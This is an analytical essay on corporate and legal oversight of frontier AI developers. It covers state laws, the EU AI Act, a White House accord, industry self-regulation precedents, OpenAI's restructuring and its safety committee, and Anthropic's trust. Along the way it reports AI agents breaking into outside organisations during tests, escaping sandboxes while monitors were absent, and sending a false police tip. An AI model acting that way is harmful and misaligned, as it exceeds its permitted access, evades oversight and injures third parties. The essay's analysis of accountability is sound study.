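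Anthropic's own search of about 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, which turned up break-ins at three organisations, shows how serious this problem is. Suppose that only three of the runs contained a break-in, and that evaluators read 1,300 runs at random, about as many records as METR examined in the Hugging Face investigation. The chance that they would see at least one of the three is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1{,}300}{141{,}000}\right)^3 \approx 0.027,$$

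or less than 3 percent. Evaluators wouldn't search at random, of course. They could use AI to scan the records or ask staff where to look, and the ability to ask is a good reason to put them in the building. But they would still depend heavily on the company's own monitoring to tell them which records deserve attention.

ABC News reports that Amodei now wants a law requiring testing by government agencies or by organisations they license. Licensing would limit a company's power to choose a friendly evaluator. Altman supported the idea of embedded evaluators in September, but OpenAI hadn't presented its own plan by mid-October.

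### Employees who report breaches

Employees are often the first to see that a company has broken a commitment. They don't have to be invited in to look, as outside evaluators do, and they can notice things the company would never think to show an evaluator. However, it is difficult to get someone to act on what they report.

Anthropic has a policy for reporting breaches of its responsible scaling policy and protecting the people who report them. In early 2026 it added more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal route is useful because someone who is unsure may not want to begin by accusing a colleague. But the company still investigates itself, at least initially.

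Internal warnings can fail to stop unsafe testing. OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face attack, according to a New York Times report cited in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. The public learned of these emails only in late September, more than two months after the attack. Some staff had apparently tried to warn the company, so a better complaints channel might not have helped unless it reached someone with the power to stop the tests.

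California's Senate Bill 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing some employees who tell the state attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may not cover an ordinary engineer who happens to see a problem, or an embedded evaluator, who works for someone else.

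### When a promise becomes law

Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, also makes a voluntary promise enforceable. If a large developer breaks its own published framework, or makes a materially false statement about whether it is complying, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. A loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone. A break-in that injures nobody, like the one at Hugging Face, might count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

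Because each company writes its own framework, the law may encourage companies to promise less. For example, one developer might promise that outside experts will test every dangerous model, then skip one test. Another developer that takes otherwise identical precautions might promise no outside testing and do none. Only the first would have broken its framework, even though it did more testing.

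The law limits this somewhat. A framework has to cover certain subjects, including how the developer sets its thresholds and whether it uses outside evaluators. The developer must also publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days, so it would have to remove its promises in public. Penalties of $1 million are too small to deter a company that can raise $81 billion in a share sale, though the publicity and the investigation would probably worry it more.

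The first prominent dispute came within weeks. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the new law. According to Fortune, the group argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment for a model at that level, and that OpenAI hadn't applied them. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, and that it had found no sign of this in its tests. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, promised to clarify it and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

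OpenAI's reading is possible, and a model that can't pursue a long plan alone is probably less dangerous than one that can. But a company that writes an ambiguous rule and then picks the reading that permits a release benefits from its own poor drafting, which a court might not allow. The attorney general doesn't appear to have announced a penalty over the release, so the question remains open.

Three months after the release, OpenAI moved its legal commitments into the separate Frontier Governance Framework, which leaves out the promise to halt development. The timing doesn't prove that the dispute caused the move. The lack of monitors in the July attack on Hugging Face suggests that the disputed safeguards were more than a formality, but it doesn't show whether the February release was legal.

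Private lawsuits are another way to check whether commitments are kept. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack under a California computer crime law. Cases like this one, and California's November suit against OpenAI, can force a company to hand over documents that no invited reviewer would see. However, they usually begin after the harm and take years.

Other states are adding their own rules. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has not yet been enforced. It resembles California's law but requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois lawmakers have taken up a frontier AI bill, Senate Bill 315. Differing state rules burden developers, which helps explain their interest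 in a federal law.

The European Union goes further because its AI Act sets some duties itself. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine them only since 2 August 2026, so enforcement has hardly started. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, that would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

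Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that most risk management was still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions had started to make parts of it a legal requirement.

### The White House accord and the planned standards body

The US government has mostly relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord's four layers. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, assign an internal team to check that the controls work, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive the results and make sure the company fixes any problems.

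The accord's audit clause is sensible. An outside auditor could have asked OpenAI before the July attack why its monitors weren't running on hacking tests. But Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The White House announced no means of enforcing it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose an auditor and agree on what the auditor will examine. The audit clause doesn't require anyone to publish the results.

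The government's own reviews are also hard for outsiders to follow. A presidential order of 2 June led to a voluntary framework under which federal officials review frontier models. The administration hadn't published the framework by early September, so outsiders couldn't judge whether a company had followed it. A coalition of advocacy groups asked for its release at that time in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

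The administration hasn't entirely ruled out forcing companies to act. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and improperly interacted with government websites. The White House responded that AI companies must report security incidents and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*). It is unclear what law would support that demand, but a company that wants the government's goodwill may comply anyway.

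The largest developers also plan to write standards together. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies want to create a standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Common standards would make it easier to compare companies and harder for each to define success for itself. But the body would have to criticise the same companies that pay for it and supply its information.

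### Two precedents for self-regulation

The chemical industry tried something similar after the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The main American trade association started a programme called Responsible Care and required members to adopt its principles and codes of practice. For its first decade, the programme had no effective penalty for members that ignored them.

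Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They weighted the emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business, before and after the programme began. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to belong. Members didn't improve faster than other companies, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly.

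King and Lenox suspected that the programme attracted companies that wanted its good name without doing the work. The evidence has limits, because companies weren't assigned to the programme at random and they reported their own emissions. But a later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013), which tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join, was also unfavourable. It found that plants owned by members raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants.

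The White House accord shares Responsible Care's main weakness, which is that a signatory that ignores it faces no set penalty. The accord has better prospects in one respect, because journalists and rivals watch all six signatories closely, whereas a small chemical company could go unnoticed among more than a hundred members. But the accord's effect is harder to measure. King and Lenox could measure Responsible Care's effect because the law required every large plant to report its emissions, including plants outside the programme. Nothing comparable exists for AI agents that escape from their sandboxes, so the accord could fail in the same way without anyone being able to show it.

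American nuclear operators did better. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. INPO sends teams that include staff from other operators to inspect each plant about every two years. It shares the plants' grades with the heads of all member companies but not with the public, so a chief executive with a bad plant has to face peers who know its grade. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when setting premiums.

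*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how INPO used this influence at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in 1987 after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had been warning the plant's owner for years without much success. After the shutdown, it told the company's board that senior management was to blame, and the top executives soon left. INPO therefore had power over a member, but mainly once the regulator had closed the plant.

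Some of INPO's methods would suit AI companies. Inspectors from rival laboratories would know what to look for, and confidential reports would ease the worry about leaks that has led to so many redactions. The companies also have some shared interest in safety, since a disaster at one would bring regulation on all of them. But most American utilities in INPO's early years were local monopolies that could share what they learned without losing customers, whereas frontier developers compete for the same customers and regard their training methods as their most valuable secrets. The body they are planning also has no government backing, so they would have to accept inspection without a regulator like the one that shut Peach Bottom.

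## What OpenAI's move from nonprofit to public benefit corporation changed

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI nonprofit's board can already stop a release. It got its current legal powers in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI turn its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), with conditions.

OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of the business in the restructuring through its power to appoint and remove directors. It lost its claim to all profits above a cap, and its mission now takes priority over profit only in decisions about safety and security.

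### The nonprofit and its capped-profit company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, so its directors had no shareholders to satisfy. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who for OpenAI are "all of humanity". Members of the public who thought the directors had neglected the mission could complain to the attorney general, but they generally couldn't sue.

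The for-profit subsidiary that OpenAI created in 2019 gave investors a claim on profits but little control. Microsoft invested $1 billion initially and more than $13 billion by 2024, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, without getting a seat on the nonprofit's board. The nonprofit's directors controlled the business and could put the mission before investors' returns. OpenAI had also promised that the nonprofit would govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined by OpenAI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could in principle have kept AGI off the market.

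The profit cap gave investors less reason to gamble. Suppose a cap limits their total profit to $100 billion, and a safe plan is certain to earn them that much. A riskier plan has a 30 percent chance of earning them $500 billion and otherwise earns nothing. Without the cap, the risky plan would earn them $150 billion on average, so they would prefer it. With the cap, they could keep only $100 billion if it succeeded, or $30 billion on average, so they would choose the safe plan.

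The other $400 billion would go to the nonprofit, giving it a financial reason to gamble too, but its directors had a legal duty to the mission. The cap also made no difference to choices between amounts below it, and it was very high for the first investors, at 100 times their investment.

The nonprofit's control depended almost entirely on its board. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019. With a budget that small, it probably had few staff of its own to examine the subsidiary's work.

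### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. The board didn't need the consent of investors or staff. But more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and some investors considered suing the board. SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* recounts that Altman returned days later. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

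The nonprofit's board legally controlled the company but not the employees who made it valuable, and if they had left, the nonprofit would have controlled very little. Many employees had stakes in the business and expected to sell some of them soon at a high price, so they had a financial reason to want Altman back. Their threat to continue the work at Microsoft was credible because Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to its existing models.

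The episode is weaker evidence about safety decisions than it may appear. The board didn't publicly accuse Altman of releasing a dangerous model, and a law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that worries about product safety hadn't caused it. The directors also gave the staff very little explanation. A committee that delays one model for a stated reason asks much less of employees than a board that removes a popular chief executive. But if the committee blocked OpenAI's most valuable product for a year, staff and investors might well make the same threats.

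### The plan to end nonprofit control

By late 2024, investors had provided $6.6 billion on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional business, Mint reports. On 27 December 2024, OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation that would run the business and a separate nonprofit that would do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more say over the business than any other minority shareholder.

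The attorneys general could have challenged this plan in court because control of OpenAI was one of the nonprofit's most valuable charitable assets. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already opened a review in October 2024, and she hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser to examine the deal. In April 2025, Not For Private Gain, a coalition that includes a former OpenAI employee and several legal advocates, published an open letter asking Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to intervene.

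On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes this to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. The department is crediting its own work, but the claim is plausible because OpenAI needed the attorneys general not to object. In the same announcement, OpenAI made clear that it would still remove the profit caps.

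OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit received 26 percent of the business, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time. It also received a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares the warrant covers.

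### What Delaware law requires of a PBC

Delaware's law on public benefit corporations would have protected the mission only weakly by itself. It requires directors to balance profit with the public benefit and other people's interests, but they meet that duty if their decision is informed, disinterested, and not so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A board that read a serious report on a model's dangers and then released the model for commercial reasons would probably satisfy a court.

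The minimum stake that shareholders need to sue is also high. While a PBC is private, they must own at least 2 percent of its outstanding shares, individually or together. At the $852 billion valuation OpenAI reached in March 2026, that is about $17 billion. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2 percent or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. A fairly small investment fund could therefore sue if OpenAI goes public, but it might equally complain that the directors had given too much weight to the mission and too little to profit.

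Delaware PBCs must report to their shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but they don't have to publish the report. An ordinary PBC can change or drop its public benefit if the board and a majority of the voting shares agree. OpenAI accepted stricter rules on each of these points in its agreements with the attorneys general.

### The safety terms of the agreements

The California Attorney General's office (2025) set out its terms in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Delaware published very similar ones. The most important term is that, on safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests or any other interest.

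Suppose OpenAI could reduce the chance of a serious accident by delaying a model for three months, at a cost of $5 billion in lost sales. The directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh the $5 billion against the danger. OpenAI's directors can't count it as a loss to shareholders, but they could still argue that an early release serves the mission because the money would pay for safety research, or because the release would keep a less careful rival from taking the lead. The rule therefore still allows some arguments for the more profitable choice, as long as they rest on the mission rather than on shareholder profit.

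The SSC belongs to the nonprofit's board, not the PBC's. OpenAI must by contract give the committee an effective right to approve or reject the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. This power is stronger than any in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework because the committee can act without showing that a model has crossed a vaguely worded threshold.

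The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board but not on the PBC's. The current chair, Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend all PBC board meetings and receives the same information as the PBC's directors. The agreements also gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board.

Senior people at the PBC must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in who controls the PBC, a change in the PBC's mission or a material reduction of its own special rights. The notice gives officials time to go to court but not a veto.

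OpenAI can rewrite its safety policies at any time, but it needs the attorney general's written consent to end the California agreement. Disputes over the agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

The terms still leave gaps. The rule about considering only the mission applies to directors, but staff decided to continue and restart the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. The agreement specifically mentions halting releases, but not halting training or internal tests. The SSC oversees model development as well as deployment, so it could reasonably claim the power to halt these too, though a company that wanted to keep training might disagree.

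### Powers before and after

| Power | Capped-profit company, 2019 to 2025 | PBC, since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Running the business | The nonprofit's board had management-level control | The PBC's board |
| Appointing the business's directors | The nonprofit | The nonprofit alone |
| Removing them | The nonprofit | The nonprofit, or a two-thirds vote of shareholders within limits |
| Putting the mission before profit | In all decisions | In safety and security decisions |
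| Halting a release | The nonprofit | The nonprofit, through the SSC |
| Governing AGI | The nonprofit | No special right beyond its powers over safety and directors |
| Sharing in profits | A stake reported at about 2 percent, plus everything above the cap | 26 percent at the start, plus the warrant; no cap |
| Supervision by attorneys general | Over the nonprofit and, through it, the business | Over the nonprofit's remaining powers and compliance with the agreements |

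The only power over directors that the nonprofit shares with other shareholders is the power to remove them. Those shareholders can remove directors they find too cautious, but they can't choose the replacements or remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Removal takes two-thirds of the vote, so if the nonprofit votes its 26 percent against a removal and all common shares vote, holders of about 90 percent of the other shares have to support it ($0.667/0.74 \approx 0.90$). Microsoft owned roughly 27 percent after the restructuring, so the others couldn't have overruled the nonprofit without Microsoft. The nonprofit's ability to block removals will weaken as OpenAI issues more shares. If its stake fell to 15 percent, about 78 percent of the other shares would be enough to remove a director.

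The most serious loss of control is over decisions that affect the mission but don't clearly concern safety or security. Not For Private Gain gives lobbying as an example. Directors deciding whether to oppose a law on AI may now balance the public's interest against the cost to shareholders, even if the law would affect how safely the whole industry develops AI.

The OpenAI Charter, which the PBC must publish as the principles it will use to carry out the mission, sounds more demanding. In it, OpenAI says its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (quoted in Lévesque, 2026, *Public Good or Private Gain?*). OpenAI also promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. But OpenAI left that promise out of the PBC's certificate of incorporation. According to Not For Private Gain, it would need to be there to bind the company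 legally.

OpenAI also attracted criticism for removing the word "safely" from its mission statement. The 2023 version included the words "safely benefits humanity", but the version in a tax form released in November 2025 omitted "safely". Gioino (2026) reports concern that OpenAI would care less about safety as a result. The omission has limited legal effect because the attorneys general required OpenAI to keep the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation and to give the PBC the same mission. The omission may still indicate what the company wants to emphasise.

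### How the committee has used its powers

The SSC has delayed models at least twice. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had formally requested two delays. He added that its requests for information had held up models on many other occasions, and that the company hadn't resisted when the committee used its authority.

Kolter was testifying under oath, so this is fairly good evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever it receives. But he was describing his own committee's work, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models it delayed, for how long or why. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything that would hurt the business much.

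In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's compliance with the agreements. Of 20 terms, it judged OpenAI compliant on five and presumed compliance on eight others because it had found no sign of a breach. It was more doubtful about the remaining seven, and called OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on three of them: considering only the mission in safety decisions, giving the nonprofit enough resources, and having a majority of independent directors. The coalition behind the review had opposed the restructuring from the beginning, so it isn't neutral. But the review had to presume compliance on eight terms, which shows that outsiders can verify little about whether OpenAI is complying.

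The coalition found no public evidence that the SSC had any staff, even though its members are part-time directors and OpenAI has thousands of employees. The nonprofit had hired people to make grants but still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He may have meant only that the PBC employs the safety researchers, which is true, but if he was describing who is responsible for safety, he left out the SSC.

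If the committee is short of staff, the nonprofit's directors are partly responsible. Under the California agreement, the PBC must provide the people and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

The nonprofit's directors may be reluctant to insist on safety, because nine of the 11 also sit on the PBC's board. In a vote on removing PBC directors for neglecting safety, most of the voters would be judging themselves or their colleagues. OpenAI must train the directors every year in their separate duties to each board. This may clear up confusion about those duties, but it won't help much with divided loyalties.

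Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026. Vélez runs the digital bank Nubank and Vince runs the bank BNY, and both banks are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review by campaigners, points to a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares. Directors with such interests may gain when OpenAI grows faster, though that doesn't make them want an unsafe model. The PBC's board decides which of its own members count as independent.

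Nobody outside OpenAI and the attorneys general's offices seems to know exactly what the SSC can approve or reject. The agreements don't define "safety and security", and OpenAI hasn't published the September 2024 document that describes the SSC's authority or the contract that secures its approval right. A decision to release a dangerous model must surely count as a safety and security decision. A decision to restart internal tests after a security breach should too, but the coalition couldn't establish whether anyone had told the SSC about the escapes that preceded the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has said the SSC is overseeing its investigation of the attack.

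### A new director and a missing report

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, to the nonprofit's board and the SSC. The deadline for a second nonprofit-only director was about seven weeks away. *OpenAI Report Card* says the appointment did the bare minimum and looked like a public relations move during an uproar over OpenAI's safety. The timing makes that suspicion reasonable, and the two nonprofit-only directors can't outvote the other nine.

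But Christiano is an unusual choice for a company that only wants good publicity. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) roughly estimated the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that developers may need to slow down. A member with those views is more likely to ask for an expensive delay. He also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", a standard that the SSC's unpublished decisions don't yet meet.

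The PBC must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The first year ended on 28 October 2026, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a report by the end of November. It might argue that the agreement sets no exact date. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to use the report to explain the SSC's role, resources and past decisions. These are the main things outsiders need to know, so a long delay would matter more than a missed filing usually does.

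### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had betrayed the charity he helped fund. He wanted the court to remove both men, dismantle the for-profit business and award more than $100 billion in damages. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. According to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, the judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims.

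California law allows three years to bring claims about a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had known about plans for a for-profit company since at least 2017 and had even pushed for one. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* notes that the jury never decided whether Altman and Brockman had breached their duties to the mission. OpenAI therefore won without the court approving its conduct. Musk announced an appeal, which the judge expected to be difficult because the verdict depended on a question of fact.

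The trial produced some of the best public evidence about the SSC, including Kolter's testimony. Without the trial, OpenAI might never have disclosed the two delays.

### The planned share sale and California's lawsuit

Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026 that could lead to a public sale of shares. By July, a sale in 2027 looked possible. A sale wouldn't by itself end the nonprofit's right to appoint directors, which comes from a special class of shares. The PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval to create most other shares that can vote on directors. But the nonprofit's board can give up its special shares, and investors may press it to. The coalition wants OpenAI to confirm that these rights, and the SSC's contract, will stay in force after a sale.

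The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which California Attorney General Bonta's office filed on 16 November 2026, names both the nonprofit and the PBC as defendants. It alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, creating a public nuisance and violating the state's unfair competition law. Both laws apply to companies of any legal form, so Bonta could have brought such claims against a developer that had never been a nonprofit. By suing the nonprofit as well, his office treats it as responsible for what the business does.

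The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation and answering subpoenas mostly with public material. A year earlier, OpenAI had agreed to meet regularly with the same office and give it "timely information about its operations". No court has yet tested the accusation, but if it is true, those meetings didn't give officials the information they needed when something went badly wrong. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had been open about the incidents and was working constructively with the office, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. He also complained that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem that, he said, every major AI laboratory has found.

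### Money for safety, or the loss of a restraint

OpenAI argued in 2024 that it needed far more money than it had expected, and that investors would provide it only in exchange for ordinary shares. The Japanese company SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment within about two months of the restructuring, and OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round in March 2026. If OpenAI had fallen behind for lack of money, its nonprofit would have controlled a less important company, and its safety researchers would have had weaker models to study. The nonprofit also became much richer, with a stake worth close to $200 billion by September 2026.

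This is a good argument that the restructuring helped OpenAI compete, but a weaker one that it made AI safer, because the same money lets OpenAI build more dangerous models sooner, and the company hasn't shown how much of it goes to safety. OpenAI had also raised billions of dollars under the old rules, so the cap limited its fundraising but didn't prevent it.

Critics say the change removed a restraint, and in one sense it clearly did. The old cap would have mattered most if OpenAI became enormously valuable. Suppose, as a simplification, that the nonprofit had 2 percent of the business until its total value reached $K$, when all investors hit their caps, and received everything after that. At a value $V$ above $K$, its share would be $V - 0.98K$. With 26 percent of the business and no cap, it has $0.26V$. The two are equal when

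$$V - 0.98K = 0.26V, \quad \text{or} \quad V \approx 1.32K.$$

If $K$ were $1 trillion, the nonprofit would do better under the new deal until OpenAI was worth about $1.3 trillion. If OpenAI were worth $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have about $4 trillion under the old rules but only $1.3 trillion under the new ones, before counting the warrant. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the caps, so the real break-even point is unknown. Either way, the nonprofit gave up much of its claim on an extreme success for a larger share of a moderate one. The cap was meant for extreme success, when AI might concentrate great wealth in a few hands.

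Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed, since it pays out only if the share price rises tenfold within 15 years. That requires average growth of about 17 percent a year. Delaying one model by a few months would hardly affect the chance of reaching that target, but the incentive would be stronger if the deadline were near and the price just short of the target.

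The old structure may have restrained OpenAI less than the board's formal powers suggest. In 2023 the nonprofit's board had authority over everything, but its most important decision, to fire Sam Altman, lasted less than a week. The SSC has authority over much less, but its powers are more specific, two attorneys general can defend them, and it has used them without a revolt. The new arrangement may well work better for an ordinary decision to delay a model, but nobody knows whether it would work at all for a decision that threatened most of OpenAI's value.

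The need for capital may justify removing the cap, but it doesn't explain the weaknesses in the SSC. Investors didn't need OpenAI to leave the committee without known staff or to keep the definition of the committee's powers secret. Twenty full-time specialists at $1 million a year each would cost $20 million a year, about one ten-thousandth of the value of the nonprofit's stake.

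## How Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are controlled

No other large American developer has a committee like OpenAI's SSC, with a power to halt releases that it promised to two attorneys general. Elsewhere, the power to stop a release or a training run depends on who chooses the directors and who holds the votes:

| Company | Who could stop the chief executive | Who could remove them |
|---|---|---|
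| Anthropic | The board | The Long-Term Benefit Trust for four of the seven directors, the founders for the other three. Founders and employees together can overrule the trust |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's chief executive or its board | Alphabet's shareholders, among whom Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes |
| Meta | The board, on paper | Mark Zuckerberg |
| xAI | The board of its owner SpaceX, on paper | In practice, Elon Musk |

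The board can legally overrule the chief executive at all four companies, but this power is much weaker if the chief executive can replace the directors who use it.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation when it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company added the trust because this legal form doesn't make directors accountable to the public or give them a reason to care what the public wants.

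The trust's power comes from Class T stock, a special class that pays nothing but lets the trust elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a plan for the trust to choose one of five directors at first, then two, then three. By the time Anthropic listed its shares, the trust could appoint and remove four of seven directors, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

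The trust can't give orders to managers. In 2023, an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust couldn't remove the chief executive or any other employee (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no such power in the 2026 prospectus either. But a board can dismiss a chief executive. If the trust wanted to remove Dario Amodei, it could fill its four board seats with people who agreed, and they could outvote the other three directors.

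When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, Anthropic's worried investors asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that he told them it couldn't. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she thought it could. Israel's answer was easier to defend in 2023, when the trust had chosen only one director. With a majority of directors, the trust has a legal way to bring about much the same result.

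It is less clear how a dispute over a dangerous model would reach the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen an explicit mandate in the prospectus to defer to the board on such questions. The directors can step in without one, because a corporation's board has authority over its business. But they have to know about the problem in time, and under Anthropic's responsible scaling policy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the Risk Reports themselves.

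The board has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has useful experience in an industry that has to prove its products are safe before selling them. Neither man is an AI safety researcher, whereas OpenAI's committee includes two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano.

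Version 3.2 of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, from April 2026, should keep the trust better informed. It lets the trust request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers Anthropic selects, and it requires regular briefings. If the trust doubted management's account of a model, it could get a second opinion from a reviewer it had approved. If that opinion was unfavourable, the trust still couldn't block the release itself and would have to work through its directors. These powers are also less secure than its power over board seats, because they are in a company policy that Anthropic has revised many times.

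### Choosing and overruling the trustees

The trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, according to Anthropic's announcement of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's appointment. Shareholders therefore can't vote out a troublesome trustee in the ordinary way. But the founders helped select the first trustees, who chose their successors, so the founders' influence may have outlasted their formal role. Frazier called relying on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

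The trustees' expertise has also drawn criticism. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, made his career in global health, and he welcomed Cuéllar for his background in law, governance and international affairs. Christiano was an early trustee but now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. After reading the prospectus, thezvi concluded that the trust still looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Trustees need to recognise when management's explanation of a safety test doesn't make sense, even if they couldn't run the test themselves.

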